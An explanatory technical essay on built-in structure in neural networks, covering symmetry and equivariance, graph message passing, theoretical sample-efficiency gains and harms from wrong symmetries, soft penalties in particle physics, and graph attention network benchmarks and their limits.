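# Structure and inductive bias in deep neural networks: what built-in symmetries, graphs and relations do for generalisation, interpretability and reliability

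## What it means to build structure into a neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and designers usually leave the network as free as possible to learn whatever regularities the examples contain. They can also build some of those regularities in beforehand. For instance, a molecule has the same energy whatever its orientation, so a designer can choose an architecture (the fixed pattern of connections and operations) whose output cannot depend on orientation. Such a network is a structured model, while one that has to learn the same fact from data is an unconstrained model with respect to that fact.

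Since the late 2010s, researchers have defended built-in structure mainly by arguing that it improves generalisation (performance on inputs outside the training examples) and makes networks easier to interpret. Whether it also makes them more reliable depends largely on how one defines reliability.

### Fitting a network to examples

The basic unit of a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function σ. A layer does this many times in parallel, y = σ(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b the list of constants. A deep network stacks several layers. Veličković's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *The resurgence of structure in deep neural networks* (2019), uses letter recognition as a guiding example. The input is a 28×28 greyscale picture, or 784 numbers, and the output is one of the letters A to J. Training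 starts from random weights. Each step feeds in a small batch of labelled pictures, measures the error with a loss function L, computes how L changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce L. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights and η is the step size. The procedure then repeats with the next batch.

Reducing the loss on training examples is easy, but a model that fits them closely can still fail on other inputs. Veličković illustrates this with a handful of noisy points from a sine wave. A straight line is too simple to fit them, while a polynomial of degree 14 passes through every point and fails badly everywhere else. This is the standard example of overfitting, and a network with millions of weights and a small training set is very prone to it.

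*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a counting argument for why the trouble arises even without noise. Suppose a function f maps the whole numbers 0–18 to the same nineteen numbers, and we observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Sixteen inputs remain, each with nineteen possible values, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with the observations. For each of the nineteen possible values of f(0), exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions give that value.

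Given f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, most people would guess f(x) = x. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9. Small families of functions overfit less, but this doesn't favour the line, because both functions belong to families of 361: the straight lines, and the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². The preference for the line therefore has to come from somewhere other than the data.

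That preference is an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) credits Mitchell with the argument that a learner can generalise only by making assumptions beyond consistency with its training data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that past experience does not remove the need for such assumptions, because working out from earlier problems which bias to adopt is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

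Every learner needs some bias, but it does not follow from the no free lunch theorems that every problem needs its own. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that these theorems average over all possible datasets, nearly all of which are extremely complex, whereas real problems tend to produce simple data and neural networks already favour simple solutions. They also found that architectures designed for one domain, such as vision, could compress datasets from seemingly unrelated domains.

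Still, assuming only that a function is smooth is not enough when inputs are large. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that has an independent bump in each of 2^d regions, where d is the number of input values. A learner that knows only that the output changes gradually with the input has to see most of the regions to predict well. For a 28×28 picture, there are 2^784, or roughly 10²³⁶, regions. The learner needs stronger assumptions to narrow down the candidate functions, and Bronstein and colleagues look for them in the geometry of the data.

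### Symmetries, graphs and named concepts

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the relevant property of a thing unchanged. Moving a cat sideways in a photograph leaves it a cat. The symmetries of a problem form a group, meaning that applying one after another gives a symmetry, and any symmetry can be undone. Deciding which group a problem has takes judgement about the task, and that judgement can be wrong. Bronstein and colleagues contrast tissue slides with road signs. A technician may put a slide under the microscope either way up, so its mirror image is equivalent, but the mirror image of a road sign may mean something else.

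A network f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x. This suits labels. It does not suit a network that outlines an object pixel by pixel, because there the outline ought to move when the image moves. The more general property is equivariance:

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) for every g in the group,

where ρ(g) is the way the transformation acts on outputs. For the outline, ρ(g) is a shift by the same number of pixels. For a network that predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule, it is a rotation of the force arrows. When ρ(g) leaves the output alone the equation reduces to invariance, which is therefore a special case, as *A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes. The survey also notes that equivariant layers, stacked, make an equivariant network. Designers can thus work one layer at a time, and when they want a label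 at the end they often finish with an invariant step such as averaging over all positions.

Convolution is the familiar example, and it shows how severe such a constraint can be. If a fully connected layer turns one 28×28 image into another, it has a weight for every pair of input and output pixels, or 784² = 614,656 weights. A convolution computes each output pixel from only the 3×3 patch of input around it, which leaves 6,724 weights (pixels at the border have fewer neighbours). It also uses the same small grid of weights at every position, which leaves 9. These figures ignore the constants b, and a practical layer runs many such grids side by side, but the reduction is on a similar scale. When the input shifts, the output shifts with it, except near the borders. This property is translation equivariance, as Bronstein and colleagues insist, although Veličković and many others call it translation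 invariance. Veličković also describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one under constraint. An unconstrained network could in principle find the same solution, but it would need far more data.

Images come on a grid. Molecules, protein interactions and road networks come as graphs, that is, as nodes joined by edges, and a graph neural network works on these directly by updating each node from its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives the update in two equations. Let hᵢ be the list of numbers that node i currently holds, eᵢⱼ a description of the edge between i and j, and N(i) the neighbours of i. One step of message passing is

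mᵢ = Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

The function M computes a message along each edge, the sum combines the messages arriving at a node, and U computes the node's new state. The network learns M and U during training and applies the same M to every edge and the same U to every node. After one step a node holds information from its neighbours, and after two steps it also holds information from its neighbours' neighbours.

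*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with planets. The function M computes the pull of planet j on planet i, the model sums the pulls on planet i, and the function U uses the total to move it. Because a sum is the same in any order, the order in which the planets are listed doesn't affect the result. A fully connected network lacks this guarantee. Eight planets can be listed in 8! = 40,320 orders, and in the worst case the network would have to learn each one separately. Sharing M across edges also provides more examples to learn from, since one scene with four balls, all joined by springs, supplies twelve examples of how one ball acts on another.

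Designers can also build in concepts that people have names for. Battaglia and colleagues define an entity as an element with attributes (a stone with a size and a mass), a relation as a property between entities ("heavier than"), and a rule as a function that maps entities and relations to other entities and relations. Designers might similarly require a diagnostic network to list named findings and base its diagnosis on those alone, or give a robot's controller a speed limit that its output has to obey. The claim that structure improves interpretability is most direct for named concepts like these. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that graph networks tend to be more interpretable because their nodes often correspond to objects people recognise, though they leave most of the testing to future work. Researchers also need to test whether a labelled part of a network computes what its label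 describes.

### Three ways to impose a regularity

Take shift symmetry again. One can put it in the architecture, as convolution does. This is a hard constraint: it holds for every input because no setting of the weights can break it. One can instead leave the network free and train it on extra copies of each picture, moved a few pixels this way and that with the label unchanged, which is data augmentation. Or one can leave both the network and the data alone and add a penalty to the loss. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a naive penalty of this kind. Start from a fully connected network, penalise the size of every weight that a convolution would not have, and penalise the difference between any two weights that a convolution would share:

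loss = error on the data + λ × (size of the surplus weights + differences between the weights to be shared)

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls. Augmentation and penalties both impose soft constraints, which the trained network may still violate.

Wilson thinks a soft bias is usually the better choice. He fitted curves of varying complexity with a 15th-order polynomial that penalises higher powers of x more heavily. At every dataset size, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. So Veličković's degree-14 curve overfits because it has no preference for lower powers, and flexibility does little harm when combined with such a preference. For symmetries, Wilson cites 2021 work on residual pathway priors, which soften architectural constraints. On molecules, the softly biased networks became almost perfectly rotation-equivariant after very little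 data and did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in. They did much better than those networks where the symmetry was only approximate.

This is a real argument against hard constraints if the goal is average accuracy. It is weaker if the property must hold without exception, since near-perfect equivariance still allows exceptions. But hard constraints do not always hold exactly in practice either. Wilson points out that aliasing, a distortion that arises when a network samples an image too coarsely, breaks the shift equivariance of convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which do not enforce this symmetry, can even be more shift-equivariant after training. A proof about the ideal operation applies to the running program only to the extent that the program matches that operation.

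### The case for structure and the case against

When Veličković submitted his thesis in January 2019, nearly all of deep learning's successes had come from huge labelled datasets with a simple grid-like form. He had biomedicine in mind, where neither the size nor the form can be assumed. A clinical study may have few subjects, an expert may have to label a scan pixel by pixel, and for a rare genetic disease the extra patients do not exist. The data also include relations, such as networks of interacting proteins, that most existing methods would discard. He hypothesised that deep learning would reach its full potential in such settings only if designers put assumptions about the structure of the input back into architectures and learning algorithms, and he tested this on citation and protein graphs, among other data. The hypothesis concerns fields where data are scarce and relational, and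 implies little about other fields.

Battaglia and his 26 co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, argued that AI needs combinatorial generalisation to reach human-like abilities, and that structured representations are the key to it. By combinatorial generalisation they meant handling new combinations of known parts and relations. A network that has learned how one spring acts on one ball can handle a new arrangement of springs and balls, even a larger one, because the arrangement consists of familiar pieces. In early tests, such networks coped with half or double the number of objects they had trained on. Battaglia and colleagues acknowledged that no method reliably extracted discrete objects from raw images, so somebody has to supply the graph, and that a mismatched bias makes performance worse. They also conceded that when data and computing are cheap, it is rational to give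 up some efficiency for flexibility.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) treats that concession as nearly the whole argument. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the short essay two months after the thesis. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped for a while and then held them back, until methods that put ever cheaper computation into search and learning overtook them. He named symmetries among the things that should not be built in, "as their complexity is endless."

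Sutton's vision example does not fit this well, because the modern networks he presents as the winners use, in his description, convolution and certain invariances, and convolution is a clear case of a built-in symmetry. However, Ebtekar and colleagues observe that convolutional networks have since largely given way to methods with even weaker built-in structure, as Sutton would have predicted. It is also unclear what counts as leaving out human knowledge. Rogers (2026), in slides on the essay, quotes Sutton saying in September 2025 that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

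Battaglia and colleagues had already rejected the "false choice" between hand-engineering and learning everything from data, and Cranmer called it a false dichotomy in a 2025 reply to Sutton. This seems logically right, and Sutton partly agrees: the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", he wrote, "but in practice they tend to". But the reply does not refute his empirical claim that the advantage of built-in knowledge shrinks and then reverses as computation grows. Only comparisons at several scales of data and computing can settle that, and the answer may well differ from one kind of structure to another.

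### What "reliable" can mean

People who say that structure makes networks more reliable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most common benefit claimed for built-in structure is lower average error. Bronstein and colleagues write the performance of a learned function as an expected loss, R(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)], where y is the correct output and P is the distribution that produced the training data. A held-out test set estimates this loss well, but it gives little information about performance under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, as with scans from another hospital's machine. Stability under shift means that the loss stays low when another distribution Q replaces P. Measuring it requires data from Q, or at least a good guess at what Q looks like.

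A guarantee covers every input, whereas a low average error still allows some failures. A network that errs on one input in a thousand has a low average error, but that one input could be an aircraft on a collision course. Testing can establish a guarantee only when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. Otherwise, it takes a proof or an architecture that rules out violations. The guarantee may also be narrower than it sounds. Exact rotation invariance ensures that a network gives the same diagnosis for a slide at every angle, but that diagnosis may be wrong. It protects against a change in how technicians place the slides, but gives no guarantee for a new stain or scanner.

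When a structured network is presented as an improvement, readers need to know exactly what the designers built in, what that improved and compared with which alternative, how much it reduced accuracy or added computation or human labour, and what, if anything, it guarantees for every input.

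## Why a correct symmetry saves data and a wrong one does harm

When the correct output is invariant under a group, a network without this symmetry built in may give different outputs for an input and its transformed copy, in which case at least one output is wrong. The theory of symmetric models quantifies how much error these differences account for.

### Splitting a function by averaging

Take any function f and average its values over all the transformed copies of an input:

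f̄(x) = average of f(gx) over every g in the group.

This average is invariant, because transforming x only reorders the values being averaged. Subtracting it from f gives f⊥ = f − f̄, which averages to zero over the group. If the group contains only the identity and the reflection x → −x, f̄ and f⊥ are the even and odd parts of f, so x² + x splits into x² and x. For rotations of the plane, f̄ depends only on the distance from the centre, and f⊥ averages to zero around every circle about that centre.

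Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, use this split to prove that symmetry reduces error. Earlier results had mostly lowered an upper limit on the error of symmetric models, which left open whether ordinary training gains anything. They assume that each label is y = f\*(x) + noise, where f\* is invariant and the noise has mean zero and does not depend on x. They also assume that a transformed input is exactly as likely as the original. Then, for any predictor f,

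E[(y − f(x))²] = noise variance + E[(f\*(x) − f̄(x))²] + E[f⊥(x)²].

The terms add up because the expected product of f\* − f̄ and f⊥ is zero. The first function has the same value at x and all its transformed copies, the second averages to zero over those copies, and the copies are equally likely, so the products cancel on average. Replacing f by f̄ therefore removes the last term, which is the mean square of f⊥, and leaves the others unchanged, so it never increases the error.

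This holds for any f, including a trained deep network. It justifies the common trick of test-time augmentation, which averages a network's outputs over several transformed copies of an input. But the formula does not give the size of f⊥. If training has already made the network almost symmetric, as in the molecular experiments that Wilson cites, averaging removes little.

Averaging can do harm even when the target is symmetric, if the inputs are not. Suppose the correct output is always 0, and f gives 0 for positive numbers and 2 for negative ones, but only positive numbers ever occur. Then f makes no errors, but averaging f(x) and f(−x) gives 1 everywhere, which is always wrong. Elesedy and Zaidi consider symmetric inputs a natural assumption in medical imaging. It is a poor assumption for holiday photographs, which people nearly always take upright.

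### How many examples a symmetry is worth

The size of the remainder depends on the learning method. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate it for linear regression by least squares, with d independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, n examples and noise variance σ². When n > d + 1, averaging the fitted function over the group lowers its expected error by

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that the symmetry rules out. If the target ignores a change of sign in one input, the symmetry rules out one direction (that input's weight must be zero). If the target is unchanged by any reordering of the inputs, all the weights must be equal, and the symmetry rules out d − 1.

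The arithmetic is easier with an orthonormal design, in which the inputs are uncorrelated with one another over the training set and each has an average square of 1. With 100 inputs, noise variance 1 and n training examples, least squares estimates each weight with variance 1/n. The excess error (the expected squared error beyond the noise, on new inputs with the same statistics) is the sum of these variances, 100/n, which is 0.1 for 1,000 examples. If reordering the inputs never changes the target, a model constrained to have this symmetry has one free weight instead of 100, and its excess error is 1/n, or 0.001. The unconstrained model would need 100,000 examples to do as well. The difference between the two models' errors is 0.099 in this example, while Elesedy and Zaidi's formula gives 99/899, or about 0.11, because random inputs are never exactly uncorrelated.

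The benefit is even larger when there are fewer examples than weights. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and least squares gives the smallest, which misses part of the target even if the labels contain no noise. With 50 examples and 100 inputs, Elesedy and Zaidi's result gives a difference of about 1.0 from the noise plus a quarter of the target's variance. Near 100 examples, where the unconstrained model has just enough weights to fit the noise exactly, the expected difference is infinite.

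There are 100! ways to reorder 100 inputs, yet the gain with 1,000 examples is only a factor of 100. The 100 cyclic shifts, which move every input along by the same number of places, would give the same gain, because they already force all the weights to be equal. A linear model has only one weight per input, so once those weights are equal, the other reorderings add no further constraint.

More flexible methods can gain more. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example, with a penalty on complicated functions. For an exactly invariant target, they found an excess error proportional to

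(σ²V / n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where s measures how smooth the target is, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space once one treats all transformed copies of a point as a single point. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from a constant factor.

A finite group with |G| members divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples, n, by |G|. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), which also concerns kernel methods, adds that the gain approaches a factor of |G| only as the dataset grows.

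A continuous group lowers d instead, so the error falls faster as examples are added. Three points on a sphere, for example, take six numbers to describe, but three of those describe only how the whole arrangement is rotated. Building in rotational symmetry therefore lowers d from six to three. If s = 6, this changes the exponent from 2/3 to 4/5, and cutting the error tenfold takes about 18 times as many examples instead of 32. Tahmasebi and Jegelka consider the result relevant to neural networks because some networks behave like kernel methods in certain regimes, but many practical networks lie outside those regimes.

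### When the target breaks the symmetry

Suppose that half of the true weights in the earlier regression are about 0.022 above the common value and half are 0.022 below it. The squared deviations add up to 0.05. The constrained model cannot represent these deviations, so its excess error is 0.05 + 1/n, which stays above 0.05 however much data it gets. The unconstrained model still has an excess error of 100/n, which is lower once n exceeds 1,980, where 99/n = 0.05. With only 1,000 examples, though, the slightly wrong constraint still roughly halves the error, from 0.1 to 0.051.

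Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved a general version of this floor. An input's orbit is the set of all its transformed copies. An invariant model must give the same answer for the whole orbit, and under squared error the best answer is the mean of the target over it. The error therefore cannot be lower than the average variance of the target within orbits, which is exactly 0.05 in the regression. In classification, the best invariant model predicts the most common label in each orbit and misclassifies every input with a different label.

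One experiment tested the effect of a wrong symmetry on printed digits, using a network invariant under quarter turns and mirror images. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the network should get half of these two digits wrong, which limits its overall accuracy to 90%. It reached 92.5%, probably because a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary convolutional network reached 96.6%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 6s, where accuracy fell from 95% to 63%, and the 9s, where it fell from 96% to 76%. On handwritten digits, the symmetric network also lost accuracy on 2, 5, 4 and 7, which can resemble one another when turned or mirrored. A wrong symmetry thus concentrates errors on particular inputs, which cannot be seen from overall accuracy alone.

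*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), an earlier paper on the same classification of symmetries, called an incorrect symmetry "necessarily detrimental to learning". The regression shows that this claim is too strong when data are scarce. An incorrect symmetry always sets a floor on the error, but the error of a model trained on little data may be far above that floor anyway.

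In an intermediate case, which both papers call extrinsic, the transformation turns real inputs into inputs that never occur. An upside-down 4, for example, is not a digit, so no data contradict the symmetry. The 2022 paper suggested that such a constraint could help. Wang and colleagues showed that it can also do harm in a task where a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the robot's workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirror image of the scene never occurred in the data. A network with mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Researchers do not yet know when an extrinsic symmetry helps and when it hurts.

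### Choosing how much symmetry to impose

Many symmetries are nearly but not exactly correct. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) distinguishes approximate symmetry, where every transformation in the group changes the result by at most a small amount ε, from partial symmetry, where only some transformations meet that limit. Digits have a partial rotation symmetry, because a 6 tilted by 20 degrees is still a 6 but a 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9.

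They derive an upper bound on the error with two main parts. Let p be the share of the group that the model respects to within ε. The part due to limited data falls as p rises, because more inputs count as copies of one another. The part due to functions the model cannot represent rises with p. It is at most (C·p^(1/k) − ε)², or zero if the bracket is negative, where k is the dimension of the group and C depends on how sharply the target can vary. For exact constraints (ε = 0), a single value of p minimises the sum, giving an optimal amount of symmetry. For a finite group and enough data, the first part is proportional to 1/√(np), where n is the number of training examples, so the optimal p falls as n grows.

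This matches the crossover in the regression, although the theorem does not cover the group of all reorderings. The bound is also only a guide, because Petrache and Trivedi do not claim that it is tight, and the actual error need not be lowest where an upper bound is lowest. C measures how quickly the target varies, not whether it has the symmetry, so the bound penalises symmetry even when the target is exactly symmetric.

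In the regression, one can calculate the best compromise directly. Add to the loss a penalty of λ times the squared size of the part of the weights that breaks the symmetry. This divides that part of the estimate by 1 + λ, and the best value of λ is 99/(0.05n), which shrinks as data accumulate. The excess errors are then:

| Examples | Unconstrained | Exact constraint | Soft penalty, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
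| 500 | 0.200 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| 1,980 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.0255 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0501 | 0.0084 |
| 100,000 | 0.00100 | 0.0500 | 0.00098 |

The soft penalty performs best in every row, with the largest advantage near the crossover. The best λ depends on the size of the violation, which nobody knows beforehand, so in practice one tries several values and keeps the one that does best on held-out data.

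### Particle collisions and the Lorentz symmetry

As far as physicists know, the fundamental laws of physics are unchanged by rotations and boosts, which together make up the Lorentz group. A boost describes the same events as seen by an observer moving at a different constant velocity. Measurements at the Large Hadron Collider do not share this symmetry, and *Lorentz-Equivariant Geometric Algebra Transformers for High-Energy Physics* (2024) lists several reasons. The proton beams pick out a direction, the detector usually measures particles more precisely in its central part than close to the beam, and some of its elements do not work. The paper's network enforces the symmetry but takes the beam directions as additional inputs, so that it can learn to depend on them.

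Hebbar, Madula and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, object that this approach requires exact knowledge of what breaks the symmetry, and they use a soft penalty instead. One version applies a random boost to each training example and penalises the squared change in the output. The other penalises the rate at which the output changes under very small rotations and boosts. Their main test was recognising jets (sprays of particles) from top quarks in a simulated dataset with 16 million training jets. They compared an ordinary transformer, the same transformer with each penalty, and PELICAN, a network with exact Lorentz invariance, which they ran without beam inputs.

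On ordinary test jets, all of them performed about equally well. The plain transformer had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.891, and PELICAN had 0.890. With so many examples, an unconstrained network has little left to gain from the symmetry, and here the broken symmetry evidently did not lower PELICAN's accuracy much.

Differences appeared when Hebbar and colleagues trained the transformers only on jets with a transverse momentum of up to 1 TeV and tested them on jets above that. The transformers performed similarly up to about 1.5 TeV. Beyond that, the plain transformer deteriorated quickly, until it classified every jet as background, while the penalised ones deteriorated less. The penalty ought to help with this shift, since a boost can turn a slower jet into a faster one. But the comparison did not include PELICAN, so it is not evidence that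 a soft constraint extrapolates better than a hard one.

The main reason to prefer the soft penalty to PELICAN is therefore speed. On the same hardware, a training step took 0.06 seconds with the penalty and 0.4 seconds with PELICAN, and an evaluation step took 0.005 seconds with the penalty and 0.2 seconds with PELICAN. But the penalty doesn't guarantee the symmetry, and the penalised networks still lost some accuracy when Hebbar and colleagues boosted the test jets.

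### What the theorems leave out

The theorems above assume that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and they give no guarantee for changes outside the group. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) trained transformers to distinguish W-boson jets from gluon jets, with and without the random-boost penalty, and then replaced the W bosons with other particles, a change no boost can produce. With the similar Z bosons, the penalty raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.4%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. With top quarks, it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 54.1%, which is still close to guessing.

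The theorems also explain little about how deep networks train. Least squares and kernel ridge regression have exact solutions, and Wang and colleagues assume a model that can represent any function with the required symmetry. Gradient descent on a deep network adds its own bias. Lawrence, in *Structuring Representations in Deep Learning*, an MIT thesis from 2022, proved that it favours some symmetric solutions over others even in purely linear networks built from group convolutions. It is also unclear whether designers should impose the symmetry on every layer. Elesedy and Zaidi leave open whether a network with unconstrained layers could sometimes approximate a symmetric target better than one of the same size whose layers are all equivariant.

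Finally, these results mostly compare a symmetric model with one that ignores the symmetry, but in practice the alternative is often data augmentation. In the regression with a symmetric target, adding all 100 cyclic shifts of each example to the training set closes the gap completely. Ordinary least squares then gives exactly the same answer as the constrained model, with an excess error of 0.001, but has to process 100 times as many examples. The same argument does not carry over to deep networks, because they have no unique best fit and can be trained on only a sample of the transformations in a continuous group. Experiments are needed to show how much of the gap thorough augmentation closes for deep networks, and whether that changes with more data and computing. Hebbar and colleagues did not test augmentation and list it as a comparison still to be made.

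## Graph attention networks on citation and protein graphs

Besides symmetries, designers can build a graph of relations between inputs into a network. The best-known experiment in Veličković's thesis tests whether this helps a network classify scientific papers and proteins. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) first described the method, and the thesis presents it alongside three others. In two of these, X-CNN and X-LSTM, separate networks process different kinds of input and exchange intermediate results. The inputs are the brightness and colour channels of an image in X-CNN, and records such as a person's daily weight, steps and sleep in X-LSTM. The third, Deep Graph Infomax, trains a graph network without labels by relating each node to a summary of the whole graph.

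### The graph attention layer

When a graph neural network updates a node, it gives each neighbour a weight. The graph convolutional network (GCN), an earlier design by Kipf and Welling, sets these weights from the pattern of links alone. A graph attention network (GAT) computes them from the nodes' features, using a small function learned during training.

Suppose node i holds a list of numbers hᵢ. The layer first multiplies the list at every node by the same learned table of weights W. It then computes a score for each edge:

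eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ]).

Here ‖ joins the two lists end to end, and a is a learned list of weights that turns the result into a single number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The layer computes scores only for pairs of nodes connected by an edge and for each node paired with itself. It uses the graph only to choose these pairs.

Next, the softmax function turns the scores of node i's neighbours into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to form a weighted sum:

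αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Whⱼ)

For example, if a node has three neighbours that score 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between the scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights.

A layer usually runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own W and a. It joins their outputs end to end, or averages them if it is the last layer. Veličković found that using several heads made training more stable. The number of learned weights doesn't depend on the size of the graph, so a trained network can run on graphs outside its training data.

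### Accuracy with and without the graph

Three of the four datasets are citation graphs. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the input at each node records which words the paper contains. The network assigns each paper to a topic. Cora has 2,708 papers and seven topics, Citeseer has 3,327 papers and six, and Pubmed has 19,717 papers and three. Only 20 papers per topic have labels for training, so the Pubmed network learns from 60 labelled papers. During training it can also use the words and citations of every paper, including the 1,000 test papers.

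The fourth dataset consists of 24 graphs of interacting proteins, each from a different human tissue. A protein can have several of the 121 possible labels. The network trains on 20 complete graphs and labels the proteins in two graphs it has not processed before. The remaining two are used to decide when to stop training.

Veličković used two layers for the citation graphs, the first with eight heads that each produce eight numbers per node. He tuned this design on Cora, reused it on Citeseer and changed it slightly for Pubmed. He used three much wider layers for the proteins. The table gives accuracy in percent for the citation graphs and the F1 score for the proteins. The F1 score is 1 when a network finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones.

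| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Proteins (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores the graph | 55.1 | 46.5 | 71.4 | 0.422 |
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | – |
| GraphSAGE, best published | – | – | – | 0.612 |
| GraphSAGE, improved by Veličković | – | – | – | 0.768 |
| GAT with equal weights | – | – | – | 0.934 |
| GAT | 83.0 | 72.5 | 79.0 | 0.973 |

Using the citation graph clearly helped. On Cora, GCN scored 26.4 percentage points higher than the network that ignores citations, and GAT scored 27.9 points higher. Attention therefore added only 1.5 points on Cora, or 15 of the 1,000 test papers, and nothing on Pubmed.

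GAT had a larger lead on the protein graphs, beating the best GraphSAGE network that Veličković could train by 0.205, but attention accounts for only about 0.04 of that. GraphSAGE is an earlier method that samples a fixed number of neighbours for each node. Veličković also trained a network with GAT's architecture that gives every neighbour the same weight. The most informative comparison in the experiment is between this network and GAT, because they differ only in attention. The equal-weight network still beat GraphSAGE by 0.166 because of other differences, such as using every neighbour.

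### The effect of data splits and tuning

The citation results come from one standard split of each dataset into training, validation and test papers, and Veličković took most of the figures for other methods from earlier publications. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, checked how much this matters. They trained GCN, GAT and several other networks with the same procedure and search over settings, on 100 random splits of each dataset, with 20 random starts per split. They also ran the networks on the standard split and one other of the same size.

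| Accuracy in percent (GCN / GAT) | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 81.9 / 82.8 | 69.5 / 71.0 | 79.0 / 77.0 |
| One other split | 79.0 / 77.9 | 68.6 / 67.7 | 69.5 / 69.5 |
| Average over 100 splits | 81.5 / 81.8 | 71.9 / 71.4 | 77.8 / 78.7 |

On Cora and Citeseer, GAT beat GCN on one split but did worse on the other, and the two methods were about equal over 100 splits. The simple GCN had the best average rank across all eight datasets in the study, which included co-authorship networks and Amazon products.

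The advantage of using the graph was much more robust. Over the 100 splits of Cora, the network that ignores citations averaged 58.2%, more than 20 points below GCN. A simple method that spreads the known labels along citations, without using the papers' text, reached 74.4%. The benefit depends heavily on the dataset. On a co-authorship network of computer scientists, GCN outperformed the network without a graph by only 2.8 points, 91.1% to 88.3%.

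Shchur and colleagues also found that GAT occasionally failed on a graph of Amazon photography products. Its median accuracy was close to that of the other graph networks, but it fell below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs, apparently because of an unlucky random start. These failures would be easy to detect on held-out data, but they mean that the median does not reliably predict the result of a single training run. Shchur and colleagues had chosen every model's settings on Cora and Citeseer, so GAT might have been more stable with settings chosen for the Amazon data.

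### A single ranking of neighbours

One might expect attention to find the neighbours most relevant to each node. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that the original formula cannot do this in general. If one splits a into a part a₁ for the node and a part a₂ for its neighbour, the score becomes

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a₁ · Whᵢ + a₂ · Whⱼ).

The first term is the same for all of node i's neighbours, and LeakyReLU never changes the order of two numbers. The neighbours' ranking by weight therefore depends only on the second term, which does not involve node i. Suppose three neighbours have second terms of 2, 1 and 0. If node i's own term is 3, the scores are 5, 4 and 3, and the weights are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If its own term is −3, the scores are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and the weights become more even, at 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, but their order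 is the same. If two papers on different topics cite the same three sources, each attention head must rank those sources in the same order for both papers.

Brody and colleagues built a lookup task to expose this limit. Each graph contains "key" nodes, which hold a letter and a number, and "query" nodes, which hold only a letter and must output the number that goes with it. GAT with one head could not fit even the training data. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. Brody and colleagues then moved a outside the LeakyReLU:

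eᵢⱼ = a · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ]).

With this change, which they call GATv2, a single head solved the task perfectly, even with 100 keys.

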